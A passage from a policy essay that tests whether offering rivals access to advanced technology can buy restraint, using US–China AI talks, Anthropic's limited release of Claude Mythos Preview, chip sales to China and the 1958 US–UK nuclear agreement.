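Beijing's reply focused on the exclusion. Stan quotes the commerce ministry as calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the appeal "fearmongering". But Amodei runs a company and couldn't offer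 China anything on Washington's behalf, so Beijing was reacting to an essay rather than refusing an offer.

The US and Chinese governments met in Manhattan on 20 September. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed that each side tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, says those controls were the issue Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

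Trump and Xi agreed on the alert system at the White House later that month. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on overseas data centres. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries.

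In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (July 2026) wrote that the American lead in models had apparently shrunk from months to weeks, though most careful measurements put it at several months. Catching up in chips would still have taken China years. Washington refused to discuss chips, the benefit that China would have taken longest to replace.

This case doesn't test the catch-up argument, because Washington offered no AI benefit in exchange for restraint. Alerts and testing methods go in both directions. The two governments did plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of non-sensitive goods each way, but they didn't tie the cuts to AI. Nor did Washington ask China to slow down, and Trump didn't want to slow down at home. One would expect the lack of a slowdown deal whether catch-up time matters a great deal or not at all.

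Leicht and Singer think Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. Catching up would then make a safety agreement more attractive to China, although it would also make access to American models less attractive.

### Access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Gordon Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that it can find more than ten thousand flaws in computer networks thought to be highly secure. Anthropic gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had anything similar.

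Anthropic didn't offer it to Chinese companies on any terms. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said the company had barred access in September 2025 from China and from majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Some people in China saw what they were missing. One Chinese cybersecurity analyst, quoted by Anthropic, wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun."

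The partners' head start over other customers was short, because Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index. Two months' early access to a capability worth 100 a year is worth only about 17. Fable 5 wasn't a full substitute, though, because its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, and the US government restricted foreign access to it within days. China's wait was longer, roughly 8.6 to 11 months from the April release, based on trends fitted in the summer.

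Firefox's burst of bug fixes suggests that even two months could be worth far more than 17 to a company with software to protect. Suppose a company has 1,000 serious flaws and can repair 500 a month with the model. If it gets the model two months before attackers do, it can repair all of them in time. If both get it on the same day, the attackers start with 1,000 targets. The value of early access then depends on how long attackers must wait, so the company can learn little about that value from its own wait.

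The same reasoning would apply to a government that feared an American cyberattack. The leader already has the model, so the government is exposed from the first day, and eight months could be a long time to wait for the means to defend itself. The constant-benefit formula can handle this if the yearly benefit, b, includes the damage the government expects to avoid, but estimating b from ordinary commercial use would miss that damage.

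The case is a weak test of inducement because Anthropic wanted the partners to repair their software, which they also wanted to do. Anthropic wasn't seeking restraint from them as rivals, so their cooperation doesn't show that early access could have persuaded them to make a concession they disliked.

### The 1958 agreement between the United States and Britain

British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress banned sharing nuclear secrets with other countries. Britain continued alone, testing an atomic bomb in 1952 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1957, five years after the first American one.

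The United States helped Britain once Britain had caught up. On 2 July 1958 President Eisenhower signed a change in the law that let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons. The next day the two governments signed an agreement that covered information on weapon design and the sale of a reactor for a British submarine. A 1959 amendment added nuclear materials and weapon parts.

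Britain had sought American help for years and valued it highly when it came, even though Britain could already make a hydrogen bomb. The simplest version of the catch-up argument implies that the offer was worth nothing, because T was zero. The agreement is still in force, and in 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from its provisions on transferring materials and equipment.

One reason is that the agreement saved Britain money. Britain built a version of an American warhead for its bombers instead of finishing a comparable design of its own. Between 1960 and 1979, it also sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and a few kilograms of tritium, which would have been expensive to make at home.

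The earlier formula counts development costs only until the rival catches up, but a nuclear power has to keep paying for new designs and materials after that. Suppose a rival that has already caught up spends 40 a year to stay level, and access to the leader's work saves it a quarter of that for 20 years. At a discount rate of 5%, the saving is worth about 126, more than twice the 57 from a seven-month head start. AI developers also have to keep spending to stay at the frontier, so a rival that had caught up could still save money through rolling access if it were willing to do less of the work itself.

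Britain had also caught up only in being able to make a hydrogen bomb. By the end of 1958 the United States had carried out nearly 200 nuclear tests and Britain 21, and American warheads were lighter and more varied. Britain would have needed years to match the best American designs. The agreement gave it continuing access to later American work, much as rolling access gives a recipient later AI models.

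The comparison with AI is closest on testing. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had been unwilling to accept a halt to nuclear tests until the Americans agreed to share what they knew. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in late 1958. Britain would have had to wait much longer for better designs if it had stopped testing without American help, but that help let it accept a serious limit on its weapons programme and still get improved weapons. Britain looks like a rival that had just caught up and accepted restraint in exchange for rolling access, which is the kind of deal the simple argument rules out.

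However, Britain was an ally, and the United States had reasons to help it that had little to do with getting restraint in return. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Washington wanted its allies to pool their scientific work. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960 but got no comparable agreement, so a country's relationship with the United States mattered as well as its technology.

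Trust also made the help worth more to Britain. The United States had cut it off in 1946, but by 1958 the two countries shared an enemy and had troops side by side in Germany. Britain also kept its own weapons laboratory, which gave it some protection if the help stopped. China has much less reason to trust an American promise of continued access. A 20% yearly risk of a cut-off reduces the value of the 20-year saving from 126 to about 40.

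### What four cases can settle

A proper test needs a case in which a leader offers a rival some benefit in return for restraint, and an estimate of the rival's catch-up time made before the rival answers. None of the four cases meets both conditions.

| Case | AI or nuclear benefit offered | Restraint sought | Recipient's wait, as seen then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 and H200 sales | Chips | None | Short for the H20, about two years for the H200 | China refused most of them |
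| US–China talks | None | None | Months for models, years for chips | Alert channel, no slowdown |
| Mythos Preview | Early access, for selected partners only | None | About two months for a similar public model | Partners repaired their software |
| US–UK agreement | Designs, then materials | A halt to testing, but only as one aim among several | None for a basic hydrogen bomb, years for the best designs | Lasting cooperation |

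The simple argument gives a clear prediction in two of the cases, and both predictions are wrong. China refused most of the H200s it was offered, even though it was a long way from catching up, and Britain accepted American help even though it had already caught up.

These failures don't refute the arithmetic, but it predicts behaviour only if the rival's other concerns are small by comparison. In these two cases they weren't, because China feared a cut-off and wanted to protect its chipmakers, while Britain saved money and got later designs.

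A fuller version of the argument, with a separate wait for each benefit and allowances for savings and the risk of a cut-off, can explain both outcomes. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because with so many adjustments, someone who already knows the result can usually find a combination that produces it. If China had bought every H200 it could, the same argument would have explained that by the two-year wait. Comparing the H20 with the H200 gives better evidence, because the wait differed while much else stayed the same. But the two sales came a year apart under different rules, and Beijing was rationing both chips.

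Another problem is that the record mostly leaves out offers that were never made. If a short catch-up time makes an offer easier to refuse, leaders just ahead of their rivals will often expect a refusal and never make the offer. Governments are more likely to make offers when something else, such as an alliance or a company's wish for sales, makes a deal look possible. Catch-up time could therefore matter a great deal in general and still seem unimportant in the recorded cases.

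Four cases like these can't show how long a lead has to be before a rival will accept restraint in return for an offer. A renewed offer of chips would be more informative if Washington tied it to a limit on training. Analysts could record beforehand their estimates of how long China would need to replace the chips, counting any it could still rent abroad, and of how likely Beijing thought a cut-off was. If China then gave up more for chips it couldn't replace for years than for chips it could soon make, that would support the argument, and if it didn't, that would count against it.
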